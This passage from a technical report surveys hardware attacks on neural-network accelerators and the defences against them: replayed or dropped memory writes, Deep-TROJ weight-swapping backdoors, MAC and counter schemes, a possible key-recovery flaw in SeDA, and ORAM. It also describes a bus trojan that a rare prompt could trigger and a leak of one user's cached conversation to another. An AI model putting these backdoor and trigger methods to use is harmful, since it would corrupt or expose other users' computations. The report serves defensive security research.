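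In a language model, old data could leak one user's conversation to another. If an enclave reuses the memory that held one user's key-value cache for a second user, and a trojan drops the second user's entries, the model would continue from parts of the first user's conversation. The old entries come from the same model, so the reply might be coherent and reveal what the first user wrote. Modern serving software moves cache entries around, so the model could instead receive a mix of unrelated pieces of text. This is also untested.

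Dropping writes while the enclave loads the weights has less predictable results, because the memory keeps its old contents. If those contents belong to another virtual machine, they are encrypted under another key and decrypt to noise. If the enclave's own operating system cleared the memory beforehand and the zeros reached the memory module, the affected weights become zero.

### Blocks of weights from the wrong place

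A swap replaces some of the weights with other genuine weights from the same model. The closest evidence about its effects comes from *Deep-TROJ* (Ahmed, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), in which the attacker flips bits in the page table so that the program reads one block of weights in place of another.

Ahmed and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the weights and has sample training data. They use gradients to find the blocks that most influence the backdoor. Then they adjust these blocks and the trigger pattern together, and replace each adjusted block with the most similar block already in the model. Replacing five blocks of 128 weights each was usually enough.

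They tried this on fifteen kinds of network. On ImageNet pictures, at least 99.5 per cent of triggered pictures received the chosen label in all nine networks, including a vision transformer, and accuracy on pictures without the trigger fell by less than one point. On the smaller CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 pictures, the success rate ranged from about 92 to almost 100 per cent. Before the attack, pictures received the chosen label about as often as expected by chance, but it is unclear whether that measurement used the final trigger. The trigger covers more than a tenth of the picture, and Roy and colleagues found that a patch of about the same relative size can mislead an unaltered network.

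The results also depend on finer control than ordinary page tables allow. Ahmed and colleagues give each block of 128 weights its own address, but a page table usually maps 4,096 bytes at a time. With eight-bit weights, changing one entry would replace 32 of their blocks at once. Five pages would hold about 8 per cent of the eight-bit ResNet-20 in *ROBBIN*, so replacing them would probably reduce its normal accuracy more. Ahmed and colleagues also report no tests on real memory.

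Encryption stops a trojan on the bus from swapping blocks, because moved blocks decrypt to noise. Changing a page table can get around this by sending the processor to the other block's own physical address, where that block decrypts correctly. But a confidential virtual machine keeps its page tables in encrypted memory, so flipping a bit garbles the entry and the attacker can't choose where it points. De Meulemeester and colleagues used DDRop to plant useful page-table entries, but in a virtual machine that the attacker owned. To swap a victim's weights this way, an attacker would need old ciphertext that decrypts to a suitable mapping under the victim's key.

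### Control, visibility and knowledge of the model

| Corruption | Control over the answer | What the user may notice | What the attacker must know | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen values | High | Slightly lower accuracy, or nothing | The weights, for a backdoor | Roy and colleagues, Wang and colleagues |
| Garbled sixteen-bit weights | Very low | Gibberish or constant answers | Where any weights are | Calculation only |
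| Garbled eight-bit weights | Low | Anything from nothing to collapse | The architecture, to hit sensitive numbers | Abumandour and colleagues |
| Old inputs | High if the attacker can submit the old input | A normal answer that does not fit the input | Where and when inputs arrive | None on a neural network |
| Swapped weights | High in simulation | Slightly lower accuracy, or nothing | The weights and the memory layout | Ahmed and colleagues |

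Needing to know the weights is an obstacle when a company keeps its model secret, which is one reason to use an enclave. It hardly matters for the many models that anyone can download. Replaying old inputs doesn't require knowing the weights, because the attacker leaves the model unchanged. But the attacker can only obtain answers that the model would give to some earlier input, whereas a backdoor can work on pictures the model has never seen.

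How easily a user notices a wrong answer also depends on the task. Someone who asks a language model about a contract will see at once if the reply is about a different document. A doctor who receives only a score for a scan has no such clue, and neither does a program that acts on the score automatically.

An attacker on the bus gains little more from garbling sixteen-bit weights than from denying service, since both put the model out of action. Garbling is more useful against eight-bit models, where moderate damage could pass for ordinary errors. Abumandour and colleagues show that this kind of attack can work with knowledge of only the architecture, not the weights. In four of their six convolutional networks, every run left the model no more accurate than guessing, even while the owner kept training it.

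## How can the processor detect altered or outdated memory?

A processor can detect altered or outdated memory by storing a keyed tag (a MAC) with each piece of data, computed from the data and a count of writes to that address. A large memory needs more counts than fit on the chip, and a trojan can restore old values of any counts stored elsewhere. Client SGX solved this with an integrity tree, which Intel left out of its server enclaves because of the overhead. For neural networks, the processor writes most of the data on a fixed schedule, so a few on-chip counters can replace the tree with less overhead.

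### What goes into the tag

For every 64-byte line it writes, the processor computes

tag = MAC(key, ciphertext, address, version number)

and stores the tag in memory. At each read it checks the tag against the address it asked for and the version number it expects, so changed ciphertext, a line from another address and an old line all produce a mismatch. Without the key, a trojan can only guess. An n-bit tag has 2ⁿ possible values, so one guess succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ.

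| Tag length | Chance that one guess succeeds | Where |
|---|---:|---|
| 28 bits | 1 in 268 million | TDX, cryptographic integrity mode |
| 29 bits | 1 in 537 million | The same mode, by Intel's other figure |
| 56 bits | 1 in 72 quadrillion | Client SGX |

A separate Intel white paper on TDX also gives 28 bits. The extra bit in the other figure may mark who owns the line, information that some processors store in the same place, but Intel doesn't explain the difference.

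The tag is short because it has to share the memory bits that normally hold the error-correcting code. The processor can therefore read the tag with the data, using no extra bandwidth, but fewer bits are left for correcting errors. Intel's list of inputs to the tag doesn't include a version number, so replayed data pass the check.

### Protecting the version numbers

Client SGX includes a version number in the tag and stores the number in memory outside the processor. That alone wouldn't stop a replay, because a trojan could put back the old ciphertext, tag and version number together.

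Gueron describes how a tree prevents this. Suppose four lines of memory hold the latest scores from a hospital's four scanners, with version numbers 8, 3, 5 and 2. The processor stores these four numbers together in another line and gives that line its own tag. This tag includes another counter, which never leaves the chip and goes up whenever one of the four numbers does. The counter is now at 18.

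A trojan then tries to undo the most recent write, which came from the first scanner. It restores the old score and its tag, sets the version numbers back to 7, 3, 5 and 2, and restores their old tag. The processor checks that tag using the current counter value, 18. The tag was made with 17, so the check fails.

A larger memory has too many of these upper counters to keep on the chip, so the processor stores them outside as well, protects them with another level of counters, and repeats this until the remaining counters fit on the chip. *Memory Encryption Engine* (Gueron, 2016), a conference talk, shows that one 64-byte line can hold eight 56-bit counters and a 56-bit tag, which use 504 of its 512 bits. Each level of the tree is therefore an eighth the size of the one below.

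Before the processor raises a version number during a write, it must check the whole line of version numbers that contains that number. Otherwise, a trojan could set back a neighbouring number just before the write, and the processor would compute a valid new tag over the false number.

### A tree over 16 GiB

With 64-byte lines, 16 GiB of memory has 2³⁴ / 2⁶ = 2²⁸ lines, or about 268 million, and each needs a version number. Eight version numbers fit in a line, so together they fill 2²⁵ lines. The counters above them fill 2²² lines, and the levels after that have 2¹⁹, 2¹⁶, 2¹³, 2¹⁰, 2⁷, 2⁴, 2 and 1. This makes ten levels, and the last stays on the chip.

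In the worst case, the processor has to fetch the data, their tag and nine lines of counters, which is eleven fetches instead of one. Usually it can stop much earlier, because it caches recently checked counters and can trust those. A larger root also reduces the number of fetches. An array of 1,024 counters on the chip would take up 7 KB and leave six levels of counters off the chip.

The version numbers and the tree above them need about 2.3 GiB, and the tags need another 1.75 GiB. Together they equal a quarter of the memory they protect. Protecting 512 GiB would require almost 130 GiB.

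Intel probably gave up the tree more because of the cache than because of the tree's depth, since 128 MiB already needs seven levels and 512 GiB needs only eleven. *TNPU*, a paper by Lee, Kim and colleagues on protecting accelerators, gives the total size of client SGX's cache for counters as 64 KB. Filled with version numbers alone, the cache would cover 512 KB of data, which is 0.5 per cent of the 96 MB that client SGX can protect but 0.003 per cent of 16 GiB. With a larger memory in use, the processor has to go up the tree more often, which fits the slowdown that Johnson and colleagues gave as a reason for dropping the tree. *SecScale* also gives poor scaling as the reason Intel deprecated client SGX.

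A cache helps neural networks little because they stream through large amounts of data and return to the same address only much later. For every eight lines of data, the chip fetches one line of version numbers, about one line of tags and a seventh of a line from higher up the tree. That adds roughly 27 per cent to the traffic. In *SeDA*, Xuan, Wang and colleagues simulated a system with 16 GB of protected memory and measured 28 to 30 per cent more traffic and a 21 to 22 per cent slowdown.

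The slowdown depends on how much of its time the chip spends waiting for memory. *GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) reports simulations in which a tree made four image classifiers 24 to 44 per cent slower when the accelerator had one memory channel, but only 1 to 4 per cent slower when it had four. A language model generating text for one user reads all its weights for every token and does little arithmetic with each, so its slowdown would probably be closer to the one-channel figures.

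### Replacing version numbers with a schedule

A general-purpose processor can't predict where a program will write next, so it needs a separate version number for every line. But the layers of a neural network run in a known order, and each layer writes its output a fixed number of times. Once a layer has finished, all the lines of its feature map have the same version number, which the chip can work out from its position in the schedule.

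GuardNN, the accelerator that Hua and colleagues propose, has one counter for inputs, one for the feature maps it has written for the current input, and one for updates to the weights. For a three-layer network that is processing its 42nd picture since the owner loaded the weights, the version numbers look like this:

| Step | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Load picture 42 | | Picture: 42, 0 |
| Layer 1 | Picture: 42, 0; weights: 1 | Feature map 1: 42, 1 |
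| Layer 2 | Feature map 1: 42, 1; weights: 1 | Feature map 2: 42, 2 |
| Layer 3 | Feature map 2: 42, 2; weights: 1 | Scores: 42, 3 |
| Load picture 43 | | Picture: 43, 0 |

If a trojan returns feature map 1 from the previous picture, its tag contains 41, 1 while the chip expects 42, 1. The chip detects a dropped write in the same way, because the old data stay in memory with their old tag. The chip can also reuse memory safely within one picture because, for example, scores that overwrite feature map 1 have a different number.

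In the example network from the start of the report, the first feature map fills 65,536 lines. Client SGX would store a version number for each line, while GuardNN needs only one pair of counters. Because GuardNN keeps no version numbers outside the chip, it doesn't need a tree to protect them. The tags can stay in outside memory, since a trojan that restores an old tag still can't change the counters.

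Large layers complicate this, because a small chip may have to write unfinished sums to memory and add to them later. Suppose a layer has two input channels and an output split into three pieces. The chip adds up the contributions of the first channel and writes all three pieces with version 1. It then reads them back, adds the contributions of the second channel and writes them with version 2.

TNPU handles this with a table that has one version number per piece. When the layer is finished and all its pieces have the same number, software merges their entries into one. In tests by Lee, Kim and colleagues, the table took up at most 7.5 KB.

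Securator, the accelerator designed by Shrivastava and Sarangi, doesn't need a table. They analysed many ways of cutting layers into pieces and found that a single formula describes the version numbers in all of them:

(1^η, 2^η, …, κ^η)^ρ

The exponents stand for repetition. For the layer above, η is 3 and κ is 2, which gives 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2. The chip repeats this sequence ρ times, once for each part of the picture. A small circuit can produce the whole sequence from η, κ and ρ.

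### Who supplies the version numbers

| Design | Data under one tag | Source of the version numbers | Trusted besides the accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardNN | 512 bytes | Counters on the chip; for reads, partly the host | Nobody, if the user checks a signed record |
| TNPU | 64 bytes | Table in an enclave on the main processor | The processor and the enclave's software |
| Securator | One layer's data | Formula in hardware | The formula's settings and the host software that sends instructions |
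| SeDA | A block, a layer or all the weights | Not explained | Not explained |

GuardNN lets an untrusted host computer choose which feature map the accelerator reads by supplying a version number. Hua and colleagues argue that this can't leak anything, since a wrong version number only makes the data decrypt to noise. Integrity is harder to protect. The input counter stays on the chip, so a malicious host can't bring back another patient's feature map. But if the scores have overwritten feature map 1, a host working with an interposer could replay the old feature map for the same picture and supply its old version number, and the tag would be valid.

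The accelerator does record every instruction it receives, including this one, and signs a hash of the record. A user who knows the correct sequence can compare the hash and reject the result. So the design can detect the replay, but only if the user checks, and only after the computation. (Shrivastava and Sarangi describe GuardNN's scheduler as running in a protected environment on the host, which would close the gap but isn't what Hua and colleagues assume.)

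TNPU uses software in an enclave on the main processor to track version numbers. That enclave's memory also needs protection against replay, so the design sets aside 128 MB with a conventional integrity tree, like client SGX. Enclaves on current Intel servers lack this protection, so an interposer could replay the table of version numbers along with the data. TNPU is intended for phones and other devices where the accelerator is part of the processor chip, and a manufacturer could include the small tree in those devices.

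TNPU also uses version numbers only in its tags. It encrypts with AES-XTS, so someone watching the bus can still notice when the same data is written to the same address again. GuardNN and Securator use the version numbers for encryption as well, which hides these repeats.

Securator's user sends the accelerator an encryption key and the settings of the formula, and the chip then generates all version numbers itself. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) extends SeDA, which the same group published in 2025. Both papers put a version number in every tag but rely on earlier designs for how the accelerator gets it, and concentrate on the overhead of the tags.

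### One tag for a whole layer

Without the tree, most of the extra memory traffic comes from the tags. An 8-byte tag for every 64 bytes of data adds 12.5 per cent. GuardNN reduces this by using one tag for every 512 bytes, the amount its accelerator fetches at a time. In simulation, its extra traffic was 0.8 per cent. Shrivastava and Sarangi object that the next layer then has to read the data in the same portions, which they found impractical for modern networks.

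Securator goes further and keeps one combined tag for each layer, so it does not have to send any tags to memory. The chip computes a tag for every block it writes and XORs these tags together in a register. It does the same for the blocks it reads. Every block that a layer writes should be read back exactly once, either as an unfinished sum in the same layer or as input to the next one, so the two results match if nobody has interfered.

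Xuan and colleagues point out that because XOR gives the same result in any order, a trojan could swap blocks within a layer without changing the combined tag. They propose including each block's position when computing its tag. Securator already includes a block's index, so the attack works only on simpler schemes that don't.

Their other objection to Securator is about overlaps. A convolution slides its filters across the picture, so neighbouring pieces of its input overlap and the chip may read some blocks twice. XORing the same tag twice cancels it out, which could cause a false alarm. Shrivastava and Sarangi count only the first reading of each block, and say a simple circuit can recognise it, but leave out the details. Xuan, Xuan and colleagues instead choose a block size that fits the overlaps. If pieces are 12 pixels wide and overlap by 4, the remaining part is 8 wide. The greatest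 common divisor of 4 and 8 is 4, so blocks 4 pixels wide never straddle the edge of an overlap.

A combined tag delays detection. The chip can check a single block's tag before using the data, but when one tag covers a whole layer, the chip has already computed with the altered data by the time the check fails. SeDA can also cover all the weights with a single tag, which the chip checks only at the end of the computation. This is acceptable as long as the chip holds back the result until then. For a language model, the chip would have to hold back each token until the check, or the user would see text from a corrupted model before the chip detected the change.

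### A shortcut in SeDA's encryption

SeDA also saves encryption hardware, but in a way that looks unsafe. Counter mode needs a separate pad for every 16 bytes. SeDA runs AES once for a larger block, instead of once per pad, and XORs the result with different round keys, which AES derives from its secret key.

Every pad in the block includes the result of that one run, so XORing two pads cancels it out. If two 16-byte segments are both zero, as often happens in feature maps, XORing their ciphertexts gives the XOR of two round keys. For AES with a 128-bit key, an attacker can calculate the secret key from the XOR of two successive round keys.

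The 2026 paper uses combinations of round keys, but the common part still cancels. Xuan, Xuan and colleagues argue that each pad looks random, which is true of a single pad but not of two compared with each other. The tags use a different key, so the chip would still detect tampering, but a trojan on the bus might be able to read everything.

Ordinary encryption engines add little to a chip's area or power consumption. Hua and colleagues estimate that a chip like Google's first TPU would need 344 small AES engines to keep up with its memory, and that these would increase its area by 0.3 per cent and its power consumption by 1.8 per cent.

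### How much slower do the accelerators run?

The slowdowns below compare each design with the same simulated accelerator without protection.

| Design | What the authors simulated | Slowdown | Slowdown with a tree |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GuardNN | Xilinx accelerator with one memory channel, using DRAMSim2 | under 2% | 29% |
| TNPU | Two mobile accelerators, using an extended SCALE-Sim | 9.0% and 8.6% | 21.1% and 17.3% |
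| Securator | One mobile accelerator, using the authors' own simulator | about 5–12% | 45% |
| SeDA | Google's first TPU and a mobile accelerator, using SCALE-Sim and Ramulator 2 | under 1% | 22.0% and 21.1% |

Shrivastava and Sarangi report that Securator is 20.56 per cent faster than TNPU, and that TNPU is 27 per cent slower than an unprotected chip. Securator's figure is calculated from these two results. It is a range because "27 per cent slower" could mean that TNPU takes 27 per cent more time or that it does 27 per cent less work in the same time.

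The rows are hard to compare with each other because a design's rank seems to depend a good deal on who simulates it. In Shrivastava and Sarangi's simulation, TNPU has three times the overhead reported in its original paper. For GuardNN, they report slowdowns of 75 and 64 per cent in two experiments, against less than 2 per cent in the original paper. The GuardNN results differ partly because they gave it 64-byte blocks and no cache for tags, so every access to data required another for a tag. Hua and colleagues had avoided this with 512-byte blocks.

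SeDA's advantage is also smaller than the comparison with a tree suggests. Xuan and colleagues also compared it with MGX, another design from the GuardNN team that generates version numbers on the chip. With 512-byte blocks, MGX was 4.3 per cent slower than an unprotected chip on the server accelerator and 2.9 per cent slower on the mobile one. Most of the speedup therefore comes from dropping the tree and using larger blocks, as earlier designs had done.

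The 2026 paper has many of the same authors as SeDA and uses the same simulated chips, and its slowdowns match SeDA's to the second decimal place, so it doesn't independently confirm SeDA's results. It adds energy measurements, in which a tree with 64-byte blocks increased the energy for memory accesses by about 30 per cent and the new design increased it by less than 1.6 per cent.

### From simulation to product

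Integrity trees have been in products since Intel's client SGX. According to *Memory encryption for general-purpose processors*, Gueron's journal article on the SGX encryption engine, this was the first such protection in a widely deployed general-purpose processor. Intel has discontinued client SGX. Apple still sells devices whose Secure Enclave detects both altered and outdated data, and Intel sells servers that can detect altered data but not outdated data.

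According to their papers, the accelerator designs exist only as prototypes or simulations. Hua and colleagues built GuardNN on a programmable chip, where it ran up to 1.8 per cent slower than the unprotected accelerator. But this prototype only encrypts memory, and the figures for integrity come from simulation. Shrivastava and Sarangi built a prototype of Securator on the same kind of chip, including the circuits for version numbers and tags, but left out the mechanism that raises an alarm when a check fails. TNPU and SeDA were only simulated.

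All these designs treat the whole accelerator chip as trusted, so they don't detect a trojan that alters data before it reaches the encryption engine. A designer who buys the memory controller from a supplier could reduce this risk by placing the engine between the arithmetic units and the controller. The trojan that Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2019 would then have access only to ciphertext. But the engine and everything before it would still have to be free of trojans.

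### After a failed check

Detecting altered memory prevents a wrong answer but interrupts the computation. When a check fails, Securator restarts the system, much as client SGX does. TDX instead marks the memory line as damaged. If software then reads that line, the processor either raises an error or shuts down completely, according to *KVM: unmap guest memory using poisoned pages*, a message on the Linux kernel mailing list.

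For the hospital, a scanner that stops is much better than one that reports another patient's score. The choice is harder for a self-driving car, because losing the network while driving is dangerous too. Lee, Kim and colleagues include such cars among their intended uses but don't guarantee availability. A chip with one tag per block could at least read a failed block again, in case the error was accidental. A combined tag doesn't show which block was wrong, so the chip would have to repeat the whole layer or computation.

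### When the schedule depends on the data

Shrivastava and Sarangi acknowledge that Securator can't handle networks whose memory accesses depend on the data. They add that such accesses are a bad idea for a secure processor, because the addresses reveal something about the data. But many current language models work this way. None of the papers tested a large language model, and the biggest network in TNPU's tests needed only 76 MB of memory, so what follows is inferred from how the designs work.

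Hua and colleagues studied a simpler case, dynamic pruning, in which the network skips some values while it runs. They emulated several forms of it in software and found that their version numbers still worked. A skipped write leaves a gap in the sequence, but the gap is harmless as long as the chip never reuses a number and reads each value with the number used to write it.

Expert routing should work for the same reason. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many alternative sets of weights, called experts, and a small network chooses a few of them for every token. The chip can't predict which weights it will read, but it never changes them while the model is in use, so a single version number covers them all. The chip would need a separate tag for each expert, because it couldn't check a combined tag without also reading the experts that weren't chosen. For a hypothetical model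 with 60 layers of 128 experts, that is 7,680 tags, or 240 KB at 32 bytes each, which could fit on the chip.

The key-value cache of a language model is harder to protect because it grows with every token. Within a single conversation, the writes are still quite regular, since the chip writes each entry once and then only reads it. But a server handles many conversations and keeps reassigning memory from finished ones to new ones. It would need a version number for each block it assigns, and would have to increase that number at every reassignment.

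Suppose each token takes up 320 KiB in the cache and the server assigns memory in blocks of 16 tokens. A 40 GiB cache then has 8,192 blocks of 5 MiB each. Storing an 8-byte version number for every block takes 64 KiB, which an accelerator could keep on the chip. Storing one for every 64-byte line would take more than 4 GiB. So the growing cache doesn't seem to require a return to the tree, but the user would have to trust the software that assigns the blocks, unless the chip counted the reassignments itself.

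Combined tags can also cover a growing cache, because the chip can XOR in the tag of each new entry. This works only if the model reads the whole cache for every token. Some models save time by reading only the entries that seem relevant, and for those the chip would have to go back to a separate tag for each block.

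## Does hiding memory access patterns keep a trojan from triggering?

Hiding access patterns defeats a trigger that depends on them, such as the fall in the read-to-write ratio that the trojans of 2019 and 2020 used to detect a new image. It doesn't defeat triggers based on a timer, a count of requests or an outside signal, and it doesn't prevent a trojan from corrupting data. Its main benefit is privacy, because the addresses a processor sends to memory can reveal what a program is working on even when the data are encrypted.

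### Reading a document from its addresses

The best demonstration of this leak is an attack on client SGX, the Intel design with the strongest memory protection. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2020) attached an interposer to a DDR4 module and recorded addresses while ordinary programs ran in an enclave. One program was the spell checker Hunspell, which looks up each word of a document in a dictionary. Each entry has its own place in memory, so an attacker can tell from the addresses which words the document contains. The attacker can learn which addresses belong to which word by running the same program elsewhere, because the dictionary is public.

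A lookup appears on the bus only if the entry is not already in the processor's cache. The researchers controlled the operating system, so they placed the dictionary where its entries had to compete for a small part of the cache. This raised the share of words they recovered in a random document from 44 to 96 per cent. The same method recovered at most 21 per cent of *The Wizard of Oz*, where many words recur and stay in the cache. When they also used another core to push the entries out of the cache, they recovered 85 per cent.

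Lee, Jung and colleagues had limited access to the recording equipment and tested each setting only once. Their processor had a 9 MB cache, much smaller than a server's. In simulations with a 32 MB cache, they still recovered 77 per cent of the random document, but recovery for their second program, the data store Memcached, fell to 40 per cent. The attack changes nothing in memory, so SGX's integrity tree did not stop it.

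### What a neural network gives away

A convolutional network usually reads the same weights in the same order for every picture, so the memory addresses it uses reveal little about the picture. But they can reveal the network's architecture, which its owner may want to keep secret. *Mitigating Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, by Liu, Dachman-Soled and Srivastava, describes how an attack published by Hua, Zhang and Suh in 2018 recovers the architecture. The attacker finds the layer boundaries from reads of recently written addresses, counts the weights and outputs of each layer, then works out which layer shapes fit those counts.

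In the example network from the start of the report, the first layer reads 1,728 weights and writes 4,194,304 values. The attacker knows that the input is a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels, so each filter has three channels. If the filters are square, there are eight ways to divide up the weights, from 576 filters of one pixel to a single filter of 24 by 24. Only four of these give a square feature map, and three of those maps would be wider than the picture. That leaves 64 filters of 3 by 3, which is correct.

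Liu and colleagues applied the attack to simulated traffic from four small networks and narrowed each to between one and eight possible architectures. The attacker can train all of them and keep the most accurate. *SparseLock* (2023) lists related attacks on general-purpose processors, graphics processors and accelerators that skip zeros.

Language models can also leak their input. A model first fetches a row of numbers for each token from a table, so the row's address identifies the token. *Palermo* (Ye, Xia and colleagues, 2024) describes how someone watching the bus could use these addresses to reconstruct a user's whole prompt, but doesn't test this in an experiment. Generated tokens would leak too, because the model looks up each one before producing the next. With 128,000 possible tokens and 16 KB per row, the table is 2.1 GB, too large for a server's cache, although the rows for common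 words might stay there.

The same leak could trigger a trojan despite encryption. An attacker could send a prompt containing a rare sequence of words, and a trojan on the bus could detect the addresses of those words' rows in the embedding table. The trojan would need the table's location in memory, which the operating system normally decides. Nobody appears to have built such a trojan.

### Path ORAM on a tree with four leaves

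Oblivious RAM (ORAM) disguises the addresses by moving data every time the processor uses it. *Path ORAM* (Stefanov, van Dijk and colleagues, 2012) arranges the memory as a binary tree. Each node is a bucket with room for a few blocks of data, and encrypted dummy blocks fill the empty places. The chip keeps a position map, which assigns every block to a random leaf. A block is always either on the path from the root to its leaf or in a small on-chip store called the stash.

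Suppose a tree has four leaves and holds blocks A, B, C and D, assigned to leaves 2, 4, 1 and 3. To read A, the chip takes four steps:

1. It looks up A's leaf, which is 2, and assigns A to a new random leaf, say 3.
2. It reads every block on the path to leaf 2 and so obtains A, C and some dummies.
3. It uses A, or changes it if the program is writing.
4. It encrypts everything afresh and writes the path back, with each block as far from the root as its assigned leaf allows.

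C returns to the left node, because the paths to leaves 1 and 2 separate below it. A's new path shares only the root with the path the chip has just read, so A goes in the root. If the root had been full, A would have stayed in the stash.

| Bucket | Before | After | Traffic on the bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | Dummies | A | Read and rewritten |
| Left node | C | C | Read and rewritten |
| Right node | B | B | None |
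| Leaf 1 | Dummies | Dummies | None |
| Leaf 2 | A | Dummies | Read and rewritten |
| Leaf 3 | D | D | None |
| Leaf 4 | Dummies | Dummies | None |

The next time the program needs A, the chip reads the path to leaf 3. An observer can't tell whether the chip is fetching A again or a different block, because nothing on the bus has linked A to leaf 3. Reads and writes also look the same, because the chip always reads a path and then writes it back. This keeps the ratio of reads to writes constant, so the trojans of 2019 and 2020 couldn't use it to find the last layer.

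The traffic grows with the logarithm of the memory size because each doubling of the number of blocks adds one level to the tree. For N blocks and buckets of size Z, Stefanov and colleagues give the traffic per access as

2 × Z × log₂ N

The factor of 2 accounts for both reading and writing. In 64-byte lines, 16 GB of memory has about 2²⁸ blocks. With four blocks per bucket, that gives 2 × 4 × 28 = 224 blocks of traffic for each block the program requests. The tree also takes up about four times as much memory as the data.

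The position map makes this worse. According to Ye and colleagues, the map needs 2 GB for 16 GB of data, which is too much for the chip, so it goes into a second ORAM. That ORAM has its own smaller map, which goes into a third. By the same formula, the two extra trees bring the total to about 600 blocks. Ye and colleagues give an average of 576 for Path ORAM and 470 for RingORAM, a later version.

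### Is ORAM still impractical for accelerators?

Zhao and colleagues judged in 2019 that ORAM needed too much bandwidth for neural-network accelerators. For ordinary programs, Stefanov and colleagues cite hardware designs in which many benchmarks ran only 1.2 to 5 times slower. But those designs use ORAM only when data are missing from the cache, and a cache helps little when a network streams through its weights.

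Palermo, the design by Ye and colleagues, is on average 2.8 times as fast as RingORAM, mainly because it overlaps steps that RingORAM performs one after another. This raises bandwidth use from 21 to 59 per cent. An accelerator that already uses most of its bandwidth has little idle bandwidth for such overlapping to use. At 3 TB per second, reading the 140 GB of weights in a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 47 milliseconds. If each memory request became 470 requests, generating a single token would take 22 seconds, even at full bandwidth. Blocks of 4 KB would make the position map much smaller, but traffic would still grow about 200-fold.

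Zhao and colleagues' conclusion therefore still holds for a chip that sends all its traffic through ORAM. But protecting the user's prompt doesn't require that, because the model reads most of its weights in the same order whatever the prompt is. The chip could use ORAM only for the token embedding table. With one row per block, each lookup would move about 2.2 MB, or 0.002 per cent of the weight traffic, and the position map would fit on the chip.

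Mixture-of-experts models are harder to protect. If a layer uses 8 of its 128 experts for each token, Path ORAM with one expert per block would multiply the traffic for those experts by 56. Reading all 128 experts for each token would hide the choice just as well and multiply the traffic by 16.

### Cheaper ways to hide the pattern

Liu and colleagues hide only the boundaries between layers. Shortly before a boundary, the chip moves a set of addresses to new, secret places, always in the same order, so the order doesn't reveal where anything went. It also scrambles the whole address space once, before the network runs, and adds dummy accesses so that it reads and writes every shuffled address once. The attacker then knows only roughly when a layer ends, and many orders of magnitude more architectures fit the traffic.

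Memory accesses rose by an average of 4.5 per cent when the chip shuffled up to 64 addresses at each boundary, and by 39 per cent when it shuffled up to 512. The largest increase was 88 per cent. The four test networks processed images of at most 64 by 64 pixels, and Liu and colleagues expect the relative overhead to be lower in larger networks.

This method would hardly affect the trojan of Zhao and colleagues, which doesn't need exact boundaries. The last layer of the example network reads about 65.6 million values and writes 1,000. Even with 5,000 extra writes, it would read more than 10,000 values for each one it wrote, and the ratio of reads to writes would still fall sharply when the next picture arrived.

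Two designs from 2017, ObfusMem and *InvisiMem*, encrypt the addresses and commands sent to memory. The memory contains circuits that decrypt them, so data doesn't have to be moved around as in ORAM. ObfusMem's reported average slowdown is 10.9 per cent. *InvisiMem* also sends packets at a constant rate so that their timing reveals nothing, and reports overheads one to two orders of magnitude lower than those of earlier solutions.

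Both designs have to trust the memory. Fakhrzadehgan, Ramrakhyani and colleagues (2023), in *SecDDR*, object that an ordinary memory module consists of many separate chips, any of which could be malicious. A trojan located after the point where the module decrypts the addresses could read them all. ORAM doesn't have this weakness, because the addresses are already disguised when they reach the module. *Revisiting Definitional Foundations of Oblivious RAM for Secure Processor Implementations* (2017) treats only the ORAM controller on the processor as trusted, and the tree in memory as visible to any attacker. If a supplier's memory controller may contain a trojan, requests have to pass through the ORAM controller before they reach it.

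Another approach is to redesign the computation so that its memory accesses don't depend on secret values. *TENNOR* (Qu, Ateniese and colleagues, 2026) does this for training networks with very wide output layers, such as those that recommend products. To save work, such training updates only the few output neurons that seem relevant to each example, but the choice of neurons reveals something about the example. TENNOR instead goes through the neurons in a fixed order and fetches the matching examples for each one, while hiding which examples it fetches.

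Running in an Intel TDX virtual machine, TENNOR trained 13 to 470 times faster than a version with Path ORAM, in one case cutting the time from 208 hours to about 26 minutes. That alternative is very slow, and these figures don't measure TENNOR's overhead over unprotected training. TENNOR doesn't hide which input values are zero, but Qu and colleagues calculate that hiding this would add at most 0.07 per cent to the running time. They exclude attacks that use timing or replay.

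| Method | Reported overhead | Still visible on the bus | Must trust the memory module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path ORAM | 576 accesses in place of one, for 16 GB | Number and timing of accesses | No |
| Shuffling, scrambling and dummies | 4.5–39% more accesses on average | Rough numbers of reads and writes, timing | No |
| ObfusMem | 10.9% slower | Presumably timing | Yes |
| *InvisiMem* | 10 to 100 times less than earlier solutions | Little, as traffic is constant | Yes |
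| TENNOR | 13–470 times faster than with Path ORAM | Which inputs are zero, timing | No |

### Triggers that remain

Zhao and colleagues mention that a trojan's maker can build a trigger from ordinary circuit logic, but they prefer to use a picture because it gives the attacker more precise control. A counter that starts the payload after a trillion memory requests still works with ORAM, and it triggers sooner because ORAM adds requests. A timer or a radio signal doesn't depend on memory traffic.

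Software can also send the signal. An accomplice who rents a virtual machine on the same server could access an agreed sequence of addresses. If only the victim's enclave uses ORAM, those addresses reach the bus unchanged and the trojan can detect them. If the processor applies ORAM to all software, it hides the sequence, but the accomplice could still signal by sending requests in timed bursts. Stefanov and colleagues say that their ORAM method doesn't hide when or how often a program accesses memory. Stopping such a signal would require memory traffic at a constant rate, as in *InvisiMem*.

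ORAM does make it much harder for the payload to attack a chosen target. In the hospital example, the interposer dropped the 3,072 writes that contained patient B's scan. With ORAM, those writes would be scattered over random paths among many other blocks, so the interposer couldn't pick them out. It could drop every write while the scan was arriving, but that would also damage a lot of other data.

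Suppose a trojan drops the write that puts A into the root of the small tree. The root keeps its old dummies, and the chip has overwritten the copy of A in leaf 2, so A is no longer anywhere in the tree. When the program next needs A, the chip reads the path to leaf 3 and doesn't find it. Path ORAM treats a block it can't find as one the program has never used, and returns zeros. Unless the chip checks for this, the network would compute with zeros in place of its data.

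### Adding it to integrity and freshness

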